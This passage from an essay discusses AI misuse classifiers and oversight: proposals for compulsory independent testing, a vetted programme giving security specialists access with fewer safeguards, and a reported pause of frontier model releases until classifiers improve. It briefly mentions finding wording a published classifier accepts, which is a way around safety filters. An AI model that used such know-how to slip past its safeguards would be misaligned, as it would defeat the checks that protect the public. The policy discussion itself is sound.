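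Amodei proposes making testing compulsory. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that he wants government agencies or licensed organisations to test models, and evaluators inside AI companies to independently assess the companies' safety practices. A law would help most if the evaluators could also publish conclusions the company disliked.

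Vetting can help wrongly blocked professionals in a similar way. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic gives approved cybersecurity specialists access to its strongest models with fewer safeguards, and that it expanded the programme in October 2026. Vetting specialists is safer than publishing the classifier so that they can find wording it accepts. But a volunteer who maintains free software may face the same attackers as a large security firm, which can prove its credentials more easily.

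### Anthropic's November 2026 decision

In June, Anthropic described Fable 5's safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most advanced) until it could improve its misuse classifiers. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he said the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" required for more capable models. Anthropic separately delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

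The two statements about the classifiers are compatible because a classifier can stay as good as it was while the harm from each miss grows. Missing one dangerous request in 200 might be acceptable for a model that can give an attacker little more information than a search engine can, but unacceptable for one that can guide the attacker through building a weapon.

Outsiders can't judge whether the pause was necessary or the June release was wise without knowing the required standard and how far short of it the classifiers fell. Publishing both would be less risky during a pause than at other times, because attackers cannot use the new models yet. It would also make it harder for the company to quietly lower the standard if investors grew impatient with the repairs.

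Admitting that the classifiers are inadequate may encourage some people to attack the models already on sale, though without showing them how to do it. The admission also gives customers and governments a reason to ask for evidence before the next release. A company that relied on secrecy could have released the models anyway and hoped that nobody found the weaknesses.
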